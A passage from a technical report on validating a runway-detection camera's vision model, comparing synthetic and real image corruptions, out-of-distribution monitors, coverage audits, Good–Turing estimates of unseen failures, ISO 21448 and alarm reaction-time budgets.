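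Their models include 26 combinations of network designs, some run at two image sizes. The table's last column, calculated from the published correlations, treats these as 26 independent models. Many are different sizes of one design, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

| Synthetic test | Real images | Correlation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
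| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that researchers no longer have to photograph real bad weather to test robustness. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* repeats the claim that synthetic corruptions can stand in for real shifts, but it tests object detectors only on synthetic corruptions. So neither work tests the claim on detectors like the one in a runway camera.

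The results for individual conditions do not support such a broad conclusion. Synthetic snow ranked the models much as real snow did, even though the two look different to a person. Synthetic fog and brightness matched the real rankings so poorly that, with this many models, both ranges include zero. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and write elsewhere that synthetic corruptions are not universally reliable. Fog and night are probably the two most important conditions for a runway camera.

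Both failures have plausible explanations. ImageNet-C simulates fog with a cloud texture that ignores distance, which affects how much real fog obscures an object. Its brightness corruption lightens images instead of darkening them as night does, and adds no headlights, reflections or sensor noise. A better simulation might raise the correlations, and Agnihotri and colleagues plan to test corruptions that account for depth.

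Synthetic frost predicted the effects of real fog better than synthetic fog did. The frost corruption overlays a semi-transparent photograph of frost on the image, which may happen to disturb a network much as real fog does. The two ranges overlap, so the difference could also be due to chance. In either case, a corruption's name is weak evidence of which real condition it imitates.

The overall correlation of 0.759 is hard to interpret because Agnihotri and colleagues did not remove the effect of clean accuracy. Their models range from U-Net, published in 2015, to InternImage from 2023, and the newest designs would outscore the oldest on almost any test. If clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with each of the two scores, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.87², or about 0.76, between them, even if corruptions and real weather had nothing else in common. Clean accuracy should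 also have raised the correlation for fog, which makes the 0.349 look worse.

The correlation can change greatly depending on which models are included. When Taori and colleagues compared corruptions with ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, the correlation was 0.35, but it was 0.76 among models with robustness interventions other than adversarial training. A developer choosing between two versions of one detector with nearly the same clean accuracy therefore can't assume that a correlation measured across a wide mix of designs applies to those two versions.

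Agnihotri and colleagues also used only severity 3 and leave other severities to future work. Models may rank differently in light and dense fog, since a model that detects faint edges well could lead in light fog but have no advantage once the edges are gone.

### The size of the failure

Correlations would be the same even if every real error rate were three times the synthetic one, so none of the figures above shows how far a model's accuracy will fall under a real shift. The size of a synthetic loss does not show this either, because a tester can produce almost any loss of accuracy by adjusting the corruption's strength.

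In the testbed of Taori and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 has an average accuracy of 41.6 per cent over the corruptions. Training with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, raises this by 16.7 points to 58.3 per cent, with almost no change in clean accuracy. On ImageNetV2, the network's effective robustness rises by only 0.7 points, from −0.77 to −0.08. On ImageNet-R, the augmented network has an effective robustness of 10.2 points. A prediction based on the corruption gain would have been badly wrong for ImageNetV2 and much closer for ImageNet-R, and the more predictable shift could not have been identified from the corruption score alone.

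Matching synthetic images to real ones is a partial remedy. For rain and for snow, *CrowdCC* picks two appearance statistics that distinguish real photographs of crowds in that weather from clean photographs. Every severity of synthetic rain or snow must then fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values for these statistics. This rules out rain far heavier than any in the real photographs. *CrowdCC* states that it checks only these statistics, not whether robustness rankings carry over to real weather.

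The runway experiment supports that caution. Moderate frosted-glass blur caused many more errors but hardly any more alarms from the image-statistics monitor, so two sets of images can have similar values on four statistics and still cause very different numbers of errors. Synthetic rain that matches real rain on two statistics could therefore be much easier or harder for a detector than real rain.

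Testing on real images can also reveal a failure too large to leave to extrapolation from synthetic tests. The runway detector that Chigot and colleagues trained on real daytime images scored about three quarters lower on real night photographs. Agnihotri and colleagues found that synthetic and real tests agreed least in darkness, so a developer who wants to extend an ODD to night landings has little basis for estimating such a loss from synthetic brightness changes.

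### When corruptions are no longer unfamiliar

A corruption test can measure how a model handles something new only if the corruption was absent from its training data. This condition was easy to meet when researchers trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, but they now train many vision models on collections such as LAION, which contains hundreds of millions or more lightly filtered web images.

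In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found similar images, including noisy, blurred and heavily compressed ones. A web-trained model that does well on ImageNet-C may therefore have learned from such images in training rather than generalised to unfamiliar ones. The models they tested averaged close to or above 60 per cent on ImageNet-C, and the better ones had nearly the same scores.

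The replacement benchmark, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions at five intensities. The table describes the distortions and gives the accuracy of a large web-trained model before and after further training on 336,000 images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Effect on the image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
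| Glitched | Shifts horizontal segments and colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as bent vertical strokes | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over it | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternating squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |

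The gains show that the distorted images still contain enough information to identify the object. They also show that a distortion quickly stops being a fair test of unfamiliar input once models are trained on it, and Li, Klein and colleagues ask others not to train on the distorted images except for analysis.

To measure how unfamiliar the images are, they used the Fréchet inception distance. A network converts every image into a list of features, and the distance compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in two collections:

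‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The distance to LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. No value of this distance marks the point at which images become OOD. Both benchmarks also start from ImageNet photographs, which differ somewhat from LAION before anyone distorts them, so part of each figure has nothing to do with the distortions. The comparison supports the claim that LAION-C is further away, but it does not put ImageNet-C inside the training distribution.

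Li, Klein and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories. The best model matched or beat the best person on most distortions, and led by a wide margin on stickers, geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard. People did better on the strongest vertical lines. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people slightly favours the models, but probably not enough to explain the large leads. Models and people also tended to make mistakes on different images, so human performance poorly predicts which images a model will get wrong.

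Realistic corruptions such as blur may already be in the training data of a runway camera's vision model, in which case they do not show how the model handles unfamiliar inputs. Distortions that are certainly new, such as a mosaic of tiny pictures, will never appear on a real landing approach. Li, Klein and colleagues present LAION-C as a proxy for unseen challenges, but their main experiments do not test whether a model that handles mosaics also handles an unexpected natural change.

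Part of the dilemma disappears if the two kinds of test measure different things. If the training data includes fog, a test with realistic synthetic fog still measures how well the detector works in fog, but it isn't evidence about unforeseen hazards. A test with artificial distortions might provide such evidence, though it is a guess that results with stickers predict results on a grass strip. Developers who assemble their whole training set, as with the runway images in LARD, can at least check what it contains. Those who start from a network that somebody else trained on web images may have no way of knowing which corruptions it has learned from.

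### Detectors across different kinds of shift

A monitor could also catch synthetic corruptions and miss other kinds of unfamiliar image. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, compared 17 existing detection scores on five kinds of shift, with ImageNet as the familiar data:

- real photographs of classes absent from training;
- adversarial attacks;
- images produced by generative models;
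- four corruptions (defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness) at the highest severity;
- photographs with two known classes in view, for which a single label is ambiguous.

The table gives AUROC for a vision transformer, a common type of network. The Mahalanobis scores use either the distance in the last layer or the average distance over all layers.

| Detector | New classes | Attacks | Generated | Corruptions | Two classes |
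|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| ODIN | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Ensemble of eight scores | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The all-layer Mahalanobis distance was the best of the 17 scores at detecting corruptions and the worst at detecting photographs with two classes. Its result on those photographs was 0.26, well below chance, so it usually ranks one of them as more ordinary than a normal photograph.

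That is an extreme case, but the pattern is general. Across the 17 scores, the rank correlation between AUROC on corruptions and AUROC on new classes is about 0.30 for the transformer and 0.55 for a ResNet-50. Between corruptions and ambiguous photographs, which contain two classes, the correlations are about 0.02 and 0.37. A developer who chose a monitor by its corruption results would have learned little about how well it detects ambiguous photographs, and not much more about how well it detects new classes.

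Results also depend on the network. Of the 17 monitors, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance had the best average on the transformer and the third worst on the ResNet-50, so a developer cannot assume that a ranking from one model holds for another.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues obtained steadier results by combining scores. Their ensemble fits a mixture of ten Gaussians to several scores at once, using only images that the model classifies correctly, and flags unusual combinations of scores. On the transformer it averaged 0.84 over the five kinds of shift, against 0.78 for the best single score. The full version can add almost 14 times the computation of a forward pass. A faster version with five scores averaged 0.83 and added 19 to 25 per cent, which is probably practical for a runway camera.

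They also found that detectors good at flagging shifted images tend to be good at flagging errors on those images, and suggest that a developer may not have to choose between the two aims. Their test is easier than a runway monitor's task because detectors only have to separate errors on shifted images from correct answers on ordinary ones. It leaves out correct answers on shifted images. The image-statistics monitor in the runway experiment would have scored well on this test because it recognised fog well, even though it could not tell errors from correct boxes within the fog.

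This comparison includes a real semantic shift, because its new classes are real photographs, but its corruptions are all synthetic. It therefore cannot show whether a detector that catches synthetic snow also catches real snow. Several more recent benchmarks have the same limit. *TASTE* (2026) tests detectors on semantic shifts, adversarial attacks and the CIFAR-10 version of the standard corruptions, and reports that performance varies substantially with the type of corruption and the kind of shift. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) is closer to aviation. It provides six sets of aerial images in different weather, a baseline object detector for each, and mixed-weather test sets for methods that detect a model's errors in use. All of its weather is simulated, so good results on it show only that a monitor can transfer from one simulated condition to another.

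An alarm is therefore much less certain to carry over from synthetic to real weather than a ranking of models is. A monitor may respond to an artifact of the generator, such as the cloud texture in ImageNet-C fog, that will be missing on a real approach. Replaying a few hundred real foggy frames through the monitor at its operating threshold would give better evidence that it works in fog than a high AUROC on any number of synthetic frames.

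## Checking whether the tests cover one system's operating conditions

Correlations across other people's models cannot show that the tests cover the shifts one runway camera can encounter. Its developer therefore needs a coverage audit, which compares those shifts with the tests already run on the camera.

### The audit in steps

1. List the shifts. Start from the ODD and ask what lies just inside and just outside each condition. Then search the field logs for alarms and discarded boxes, the maintenance records for new parts and software, and the incident reports for events that nobody expected.
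2. Map each shift to a perturbation family that imitates it, or write "none".
3. For each mapped shift, collect a small set of real images and make a synthetic version of each view. Compare the error rate, the alarm rate and the distance in feature space.
4. Build new tests for shifts that have no family and for those where the comparison failed.
5. Estimate how much the list leaves out, and rank the shifts that still lack good tests.

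A checklist helps with step 1. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes five groups of triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off hazardous behaviour in an automated car. They are the environment, the road infrastructure, communication and other interference, other road users, and the car's own behaviour. For a landing aircraft, the equivalents are weather and light, the airport, interference with data links, other traffic, and the aircraft's own motion. Ferreira and colleagues add sensor hardware defects.

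The entries in this audit of the runway camera are illustrative.

| Shift | Where the developer learns of it | Perturbation family | Real images to match | What still needs a new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | ODD; weather reports | Depth-aware fog | Approaches at recorded visibilities | Patchy fog; glow around runway lights |
| Low sun | Evening alarms in the field logs | Brightness and contrast, in part | One approach at noon and near sunset | Lens flare; long shadows; glare off wet paving |
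| Wet lens | Crew reports; cleaning records | Local blur, in part | One view through a dry and a sprayed lens cover | Drops that bend the image and move in the airflow |
| Replaced camera | Maintenance records | Noise, blur, colour change, small rotation | One scene through the old and new cameras | A wider field of view |
| Unfamiliar runway layout | Route plans; runway database | None | None possible | Parallel and crossing runways |
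| Vehicle on the runway | Incident reports | None | None possible | Vehicles of several sizes and distances |

The published ODD excludes fog, but "clear daylight" permits a low sun and a lens still wet from a shower the aircraft left ten minutes earlier. An audit that listed only ODD violations would miss both conditions.

### Shifts that no pixel-level perturbation can represent

No perturbation family covers the unfamiliar layout or the vehicle, because noise, blur and fog change how a scene looks without adding anything to it. An adversarial perturbation might cause the same wrong bounding box as a fire engine on the runway, but a detector that resists the perturbation may still fail when a fire engine appears.

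Unfamiliar layouts are probably common. Bougacha and colleagues report that airports with two or more runways handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic, whereas the first version of LARD covered only single-runway airports. The ODD requires the aircraft to be in the approach cone of exactly one runway, but a second runway can still be in view. If two parallel runways are 300 metres apart, an aircraft lined up with one of them at 3 nautical miles is in both cones, because the cone's 4-degree limit allows about 390 metres to either side. The check therefore rejects the frame. At 2 nautical miles, the limit is about 260 metres, so the frame passes with both runways in view, even though the detector may never have trained on images showing two.

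The vehicle does not change the correct output, because the detector has to draw the same box around the runway whether or not a vehicle is on it. The detector could therefore pass every test in that row while the aircraft descends towards an obstacle. Unless the vehicle hides part of the runway, which would violate the ODD, the audit should assign this hazard to another component, such as an obstacle detector.

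Some of the mapped rows are also incomplete. A tester can crop old frames to imitate a replacement camera with a narrower lens, but the tester cannot imitate a wider lens because the old frames don't contain the extra scenery.

### Comparing matched real and synthetic images

For fog, an aircraft can fly the same approach on a clear day and a foggy one. The tester then adds synthetic fog to the clear frames at the visibility recorded on the foggy day. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) notes that existing real fog datasets typically have no visibility labels, which makes them unsuitable for controlled evaluation.

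Suppose a tester has 100 matched pairs, each from a separate approach. The detector fails on both images in 8 pairs, on only the real image in 14, on only the synthetic image in 3, and on neither in 75. Its error rate is therefore 22 per cent in real fog and 11 per cent in synthetic fog. If real and synthetic fog were equally hard for the detector, the 17 pairs with different results would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would occur by chance only 1.3 per cent of the time. The tester should revise the synthetic fog and check it on new pairs.

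Even if the measured error rates on real and synthetic images are equal, the true rates may differ. If 10 pairs failed only on the real image and 10 only on the synthetic one, the true difference could still be about 9 percentage points in either direction. The tester should also count the pairs in which only one image triggers an alarm, to check whether the monitor responds to artefacts of the image generator.

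Feature-space distance can help to show whether the synthetic images resemble real ones. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, use a general-purpose vision network to convert each image into a list of features. They fit one Gaussian to the features of real foggy images and another to those of real images from all the bad conditions together. The score is the difference between two Mahalanobis distances:

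d_rel = d_fog − d_all.

Subtracting d_all removes much of what the street scenes have in common, such as roads and buildings. With features from one network, held-out real images scored between 0.2 and 3.2 on average, depending on the condition. Images from the best editing model averaged 46.5, and those from the best rule-based library averaged 201.5. Part of this gap arises because the synthetic images were made from different scenes than the real ones. Matched pairs would largely avoid this. If there are fewer real images than features, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the tester has to reduce the number of features before computing the distance.

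Even when a model's outputs for a real image and its synthetic version agree, the model may be relying on different parts of each. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, using 96 real street photographs, synthetic versions from ten image generators, and three fixed driving models. For each image, they searched for a small change that would move the model's output by a set amount. They mapped the pixels that changed most, which show which parts of the image the output depends on, and compared the maps for the real and synthetic images.

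In 426 of 2,880 comparisons (15 per cent), the synthetic image ranked well on appearance and output agreement but poorly on the match between maps. Across 60 further pairs, output agreement barely correlated with map distance (−0.07 to −0.02). The 15 per cent is not a general failure rate, because images were ranked relative to the others in the experiment, and "appearance" means similarity to a simulator image that the generator was meant to reproduce. The maps are also noisy. For two of the three models, a second method of making the maps did not reliably rank the generators in the same order. Someone testing a runway detector could still use the maps to find pairs worth inspecting, for example one where the detector relies on the painted markings in real haze but on the grass border in synthetic haze.

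### Ways to fill the gaps

| Method | What it can represent | How testers check its realism | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based rendering | Effects with known optics, such as fog droplets or water on glass | Compare it with measured visibility and light | Correct equations can have wrong inputs |
| Depth-aware corruption | Fog that obscures distant objects more | Ask people to compare images; use matched pairs | The depth map may be wrong, or real fog may be patchy |
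| Simulation | New layouts, vehicles, sun angles and whole approaches | Train on simulated images and test on real ones, and the reverse | The detector may respond to the rendering style |
| Image generation or editing | Night, wet surfaces, inserted vehicles | Use human or model judges and feature-space distance | The edit may change the scene and make its label wrong |
| Staged field recording | Whatever a crew can safely arrange | Compare the staged conditions with the field logs | It covers few sites and mostly convenient days |

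*Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* uses physics-based rendering to model fog as droplets with randomly distributed sizes. It multiplies the light each droplet removes by the droplet concentration to get the fog's density. Its three fog settings, with visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres, were chosen for road scenes and would be too dense to be useful for a runway camera. With 75-metre visibility, only 0.3 per cent of the runway's light would reach the camera even at the near end of the approach cone.

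**Depth-aware corruption.** *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) introduces Clear2Fog, a synthetic fog method with improved estimates of depth and airlight. People judged its fog more realistic than an older method's in 93 per cent of 440 side-by-side comparisons. Both images in each comparison were synthetic, so the result does not show that Clear2Fog matches real fog. According to the paper, detection scores cannot measure how realistic an image looks. A realistic appearance is also poor evidence that a detector will make the same errors on synthetic fog as on real fog.

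Simulation is the natural choice for testing unfamiliar layouts. The second version of LARD stores each aircraft position, attitude, date and time in a file that five tools can render. It also accepts recorded flight paths, so a tester can reproduce the view from a real approach and compare it with the real frame. Bougacha and colleagues note that two of the tools are flight simulators, which can also vary the clouds and weather.

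Quality control can make simulated data unrealistically clean. The 980 or so runways should have produced about 147,000 images, but Bougacha and colleagues removed faulty ones, including those with degraded or missing markings, which left around 110,000. Many of these flaws came from the satellite imagery, but real runways also have worn paint, so a tester who needs that condition has to add it back to the data.

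*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) checked the realism of simulated road scenes by training lane detectors on simulated images and testing them on real ones, and the reverse. It also had 100 people and several driving models rate the images. The driving models' average ratings were 4.23 for simulated images and 4.32 for real ones. But the lane detector results, which are more relevant to a detector test, still showed a gap between simulated and real images. Adding a small number of real images to the training data narrowed it.

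Ruck and colleagues used image-editing models and rule-based libraries to add fog, rain, snow and night to 40 clear-day street photographs, then had three vision-language models judge whether each result was convincing and preserved the scene. The best editing model had an acceptance rate of 94.8 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent for the best rule-based library. The rule-based libraries did best on fog, with acceptance rates of 62 and 64 per cent.

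The judges also accepted 93.3 per cent of real rain photographs, the same rate as for the best editor's rain. But they assessed each edited image beside its original and each real photograph alone, so the two rates are not directly comparable. One judge accepted 99.4 per cent of real images but only 43.8 per cent of edited ones, which suggests that it detected flaws the others missed. Ruck and colleagues, who work for the company Advai, did not check the judgements against human ones.

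For two of the better editors, 74 and 67 per cent of the judges' rejections were solely because the edit had altered the scene. This matters for a runway test because the label comes from the original photograph. If the editor moves a 100-pixel-wide runway sideways by 20 pixels, a perfect detection has an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67, with the old label and counts as an error under the 0.7 rule. Someone therefore has to check every label after editing.

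*LangDriveCTRL* (2025) edits recorded driving scenes by inserting, removing or replacing vehicles, following instructions such as "insert a black SUV 10 meters in front". A similar tool could add a fire engine to a runway scene, though testers would need to check the fire engine's shadow and size at each distance.

Real images avoid rendering artefacts, but a crew will rarely fly in the worst conditions to collect them. Some conditions can be staged instead. Spraying a lens cover or swapping cameras on the ground is cheap, and a drone could film a vehicle on a closed runway. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) already includes manually labelled images from real landings alongside its synthetic ones. Dario and colleagues left these out of their runway experiment because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images. A coverage audit would include them, because the change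 from synthetic to real images is one of the shifts the detector would encounter in operation.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

Suppose the field logs hold 500 anomalies, which engineers have sorted into types, and 40 of them are the only examples of their type. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next anomaly will be of a new type as

number of types seen once / number of anomalies = 40/500 = 8 per cent.

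The reason is that if we remove one anomaly at random, its type is missing from the other 499 only if it was one of the 40. The estimate is slightly too high on average because it describes a log of 499 anomalies instead of 500, but the bias here is at most 0.2 percentage points.

The 8 per cent applies to the next anomaly, not the next frame. If one approach in 50 produces an anomaly, a new type should appear about once in 625 approaches. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that results of this kind concern the total probability of all unseen events, not the probability of a particular one, such as a vehicle on the runway.

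The answer depends on how engineers define a type. If they treat one drop on the lens and two drops as separate types, the number of types seen once will rise. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not address it.

A type with only one example is also poorly tested. Good–Turing estimates the combined probability of types seen exactly once as twice the number of types seen twice, divided by the number of anomalies. With 15 types seen twice among 500 anomalies, this is 30/500, or 6 per cent. Adding the roughly 8 per cent for unseen types gives about a 14 per cent chance that the next anomaly will be of a type with at most one example in the log. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops this idea for deployed machine-learning systems, with a threshold for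 how many examples each operating state needs.

The estimate also needs a margin of error. A simple way to get one is to keep the list of types fixed and sort the next 100 anomalies. If 8 fit none of the listed types, the chance that an anomaly will be of an unlisted type is below 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

If the log contains n independent trials and no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. For 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. This comes from setting the chance of no failures, (1 − p)^3000, equal to 0.05 and solving for p, the probability that a trial fails.

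This calculation assumes that the tester chose the number of trials in advance. A tester who restarts the count after every failure and stops at the first clean run of 3,000 trials will eventually get one at almost any failure rate. Li, Hays and colleagues avoid this problem with a bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. In a simplified version, the tester wants to know whether the chance of a new failure type is still at least 1 per cent, and starts with a score of 1. Each trial without a new type multiplies the score by 1.01, and each trial with one multiplies it by 0.01. If the chance really is 1 per cent or more, the score has at most a 5 per cent probability of ever reaching 20. If no new types appear, the score reaches 20 after 302 trials, almost the same number as under the rule of three.

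One new type cuts the score by 99 per cent, so the full method spreads its bets across many starting times and sizes. On records of AI coding agents, it gave tighter limits than a standard Good–Turing bound. Li, Hays and colleagues did not test it on cameras.

### How correlated frames, seasons and regions break the estimates

Three thousand frames at ten per second cover only 300 seconds, or about four approaches. If the detector either works or fails for a whole approach, the tester has four trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 53 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. If all four approaches were to the same runway on the same afternoon, they may count as little more than one trial.

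Repeated frames also make the Good–Turing estimate too low. If each of the 40 rare anomalies lasts for 20 frames and the tester counts every frame, none of their types appears only once, and the estimate falls from 8 per cent to zero. The tester should count each event once, and may need to count events with the same cause as one anomaly, such as those caused by one dirty lens over a week.

Seasons are harder to correct for. Suppose a camera completes 3,000 independent approaches between April and September without failing. If a quarter of the year's approaches take place in winter, these trials put no limit on the winter failure rate. Without further assumptions, the limit for the whole year is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 100, or about 25 per cent. Spreading the 3,000 trials evenly over twelve combinations of season and region, again without a failure, would give a limit of 1.2 per cent for each.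 This is higher than 0.1 per cent, but calculating a limit for each combination shows which conditions have little evidence.

Li, Hays and colleagues prove that the chance of an unseen failure can only fall as testing continues, provided that the inputs come from the same distribution, but a new route can raise it again. They extend their method to tests whose mix of inputs differs in a known way from the mix in deployment. However, reweighting the tests cannot provide information about a season that they left out completely.

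### What ISO 21448 asks for

ISO 21448 is a road-vehicle standard for hazards that occur even when every part works as designed. For example, low sun may blind a working camera and cause the car to brake wrongly. The standard's term for freedom from unreasonable risk of this kind is safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The standard does not apply to aircraft, but the developer of a runway camera can use the same approach.

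*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that SOTIF classifies scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they are known beforehand. Developers test the system against known unsafe scenarios and improve it. Unknown unsafe scenarios need a different kind of evidence because nobody can write individual tests for them. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 requires developers to explicitly evaluate the risk from known scenarios, use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough, and document both.

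The standard also requires the developer to account for dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions. Suppose sun glare affects 2 per cent of approaches, and 10 per cent of approaches are evening landings towards the west. If the two were independent, both would occur on 0.2 per cent of approaches. But if glare occurs only on those landings, both occur on 2 per cent.

ISO 21448 leaves much of the method to the developer. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) found that the standard's predecessor required developers to identify triggering events but did not specify the perception tests. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes one method, in which the tester compares performance with and without each suspected condition and finds the level at which the condition begins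 to affect it. A coverage audit would supply the suspected conditions and show which ones the existing tests can simulate.

### The objection that no list is complete

Like the assumption register, an audit can check only what is on its list. Ferreira and colleagues consider it impossible to validate a complete ODD because images have so many dimensions. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough triggering events may be too expensive if they have a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare events together make up much of the risk.

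Suppose there are 10,000 unknown hazards, each occurring on one approach in 10 million. Together they affect one approach in 1,000. If the developer finds and fixes 100 of them, 99 per cent of that risk remains.

An incomplete audit can still be useful, because it bounds and ranks the risks that remain. If 500 logged anomalies came evenly from those 10,000 hazards, about 475 would be the only one of their type, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next anomaly is a new type would be 95 per cent. The developer would then know that extending the list was not working and that the system needed another safeguard, such as a second source of position. This answers the objection only in part, since a bound can show that a system is not ready even when the developer has no affordable way to improve it.

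Ranking shifts works best with upper limits on error rates rather than average error rates, because missing evidence then raises a shift's priority. Suppose low sun affects 5 per cent of approaches and the detector has made no errors in 300 independent recordings of it. The upper limit on the detector's error rate in low sun is 1 per cent, so low sun could cause errors on up to 0.05 per cent of all approaches. An unfamiliar layout might affect only 1 per cent of approaches, but without any tests the upper limit is 100 per cent, so the layout could cause errors on up to 1 per cent of all approaches. The developer should test the layout first, unless its errors would do much less harm.

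A more serious weakness is that Good–Turing counts only logged anomalies. If the log contains only alarms, it omits any wrong bounding box that was predicted with high confidence and raised no alarm, and no calculation on the log can recover that error. The developer can reduce this problem by having a person label one randomly chosen frame from every approach, whether or not a monitor raised an alarm.

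These labelled frames can also reveal conditions missing from the list. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) compares observed results with predictions from a model of the known conditions. At a 5 per cent significance level, about 25 of 500 scenes should fall outside the predictions by chance. If 60 do, the method attributes the excess to an unlisted triggering condition, and engineers can look for what those scenes have in common. The excess could also mean that the model describes a known condition badly, so engineers should check for this before adding a row to the audit.

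## Responding to alarms, and the record of a deployed camera monitor

An alarm prevents an accident only if a safe response can finish before the vehicle reaches the hazard. A monitor that catches most errors within its false-alarm limit is still of little use if its alarms come too late to act on.

### A reaction-time budget

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) drives into fog. Its camera takes 30 frames per second, and its monitor raises an alarm after ten bad frames. The driver takes three seconds to look up, understand the warning and take control, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

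| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor confirms the fog over ten frames | 0.33 s | 10 m |
| Driver takes over | 3 s | 90 m |
| Car brakes to a stop | 5 s | 75 m |
| Total | 8.33 s | 175 m |

In general, the distance needed is

D = v(t₁ + t₂) + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t₁ the confirmation time, t₂ the takeover time and a the braking deceleration.

Suppose fog hides a stopped lorry until the car is 100 metres away. If the monitor reacts only when the lorry should be in view and the detector misses it, confirmation and takeover use up the whole 100 metres, and the car hits the lorry at full speed just as the driver takes control. The monitor therefore has to react to the fog itself, which the car enters before the lorry comes into view. If the fog begins 200 metres before the lorry and the first bad frame comes at the edge of the fog, the car stops with 25 metres to spare.

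Setting D to 100 metres and solving for v gives 20 metres per second. With these timings, that is the highest speed at which the car can stop if the alarm process starts 100 metres from the lorry.

Shortening the confirmation from ten frames to three is a poor way to save distance, because it saves only 7 metres and will probably cause more false alarms. If the driver takes two seconds longer to take over, the car travels another 60 metres. The three-second takeover time is an assumption, and some drivers will need far longer. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a crash on 13 October 2026 in which a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in California and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with the driver-assistance system on, but they have not independently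 confirmed that it was active.

The runway camera has a similar problem. Its register allows one second for a weather alert to reach the crew. If the crew need three more seconds to act, an aircraft at 70 metres per second covers 280 metres in those four seconds. The near end of the approach cone is at 148 metres, so the alert process has to start at least 428 metres out for the crew to begin a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) by that point.

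### Choosing a response

Some conditions have a simple remedy, such as using wipers for rain or changing the exposure for a bright light. If that does not restore the view, the system has four main options.

| Response | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce speed | Control of the speed, and traffic behind that can react | The hazard is already close |
| Rely on another sensor | A sensor that still works in the same conditions, and evidence that it is good enough alone | The vehicle has no such sensor, or both sensors share the fault |
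| Hand over to a person | An alert person, a clear warning, a usable view and enough time | The person is distracted or cannot see either |
| Stop | A safe place, and enough perception to reach it | The vehicle is in a live traffic lane or in the air |

Reducing speed works well alongside a handover. If the car in the example slows at 2 metres per second squared during the three seconds the driver needs to take over, it covers 81 metres instead of 90 and its speed drops to 24 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes 48 metres, so the total distance falls from 175 metres to 139. Gentle slowing also does less harm than a full stop if the alarm is false, so the system can start slowing after three bad frames and alert the driver after ten.

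Another sensor helps only if it still works in the condition that impairs the camera. A second camera beside the first can take over if the first camera's chip fails, but fog impairs both. Fog does not affect satellite navigation, but on the runway approach it must be accurate enough to replace the camera at that distance.

Handing control to the driver is best for faults that affect only the camera. When dirt covers the lens, the driver can still see through a clean windscreen. In thick fog, the driver may see no better than the camera, so slowing down matters more. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that human intervention offers limited protection when the operator lacks the information, time or authority to act.

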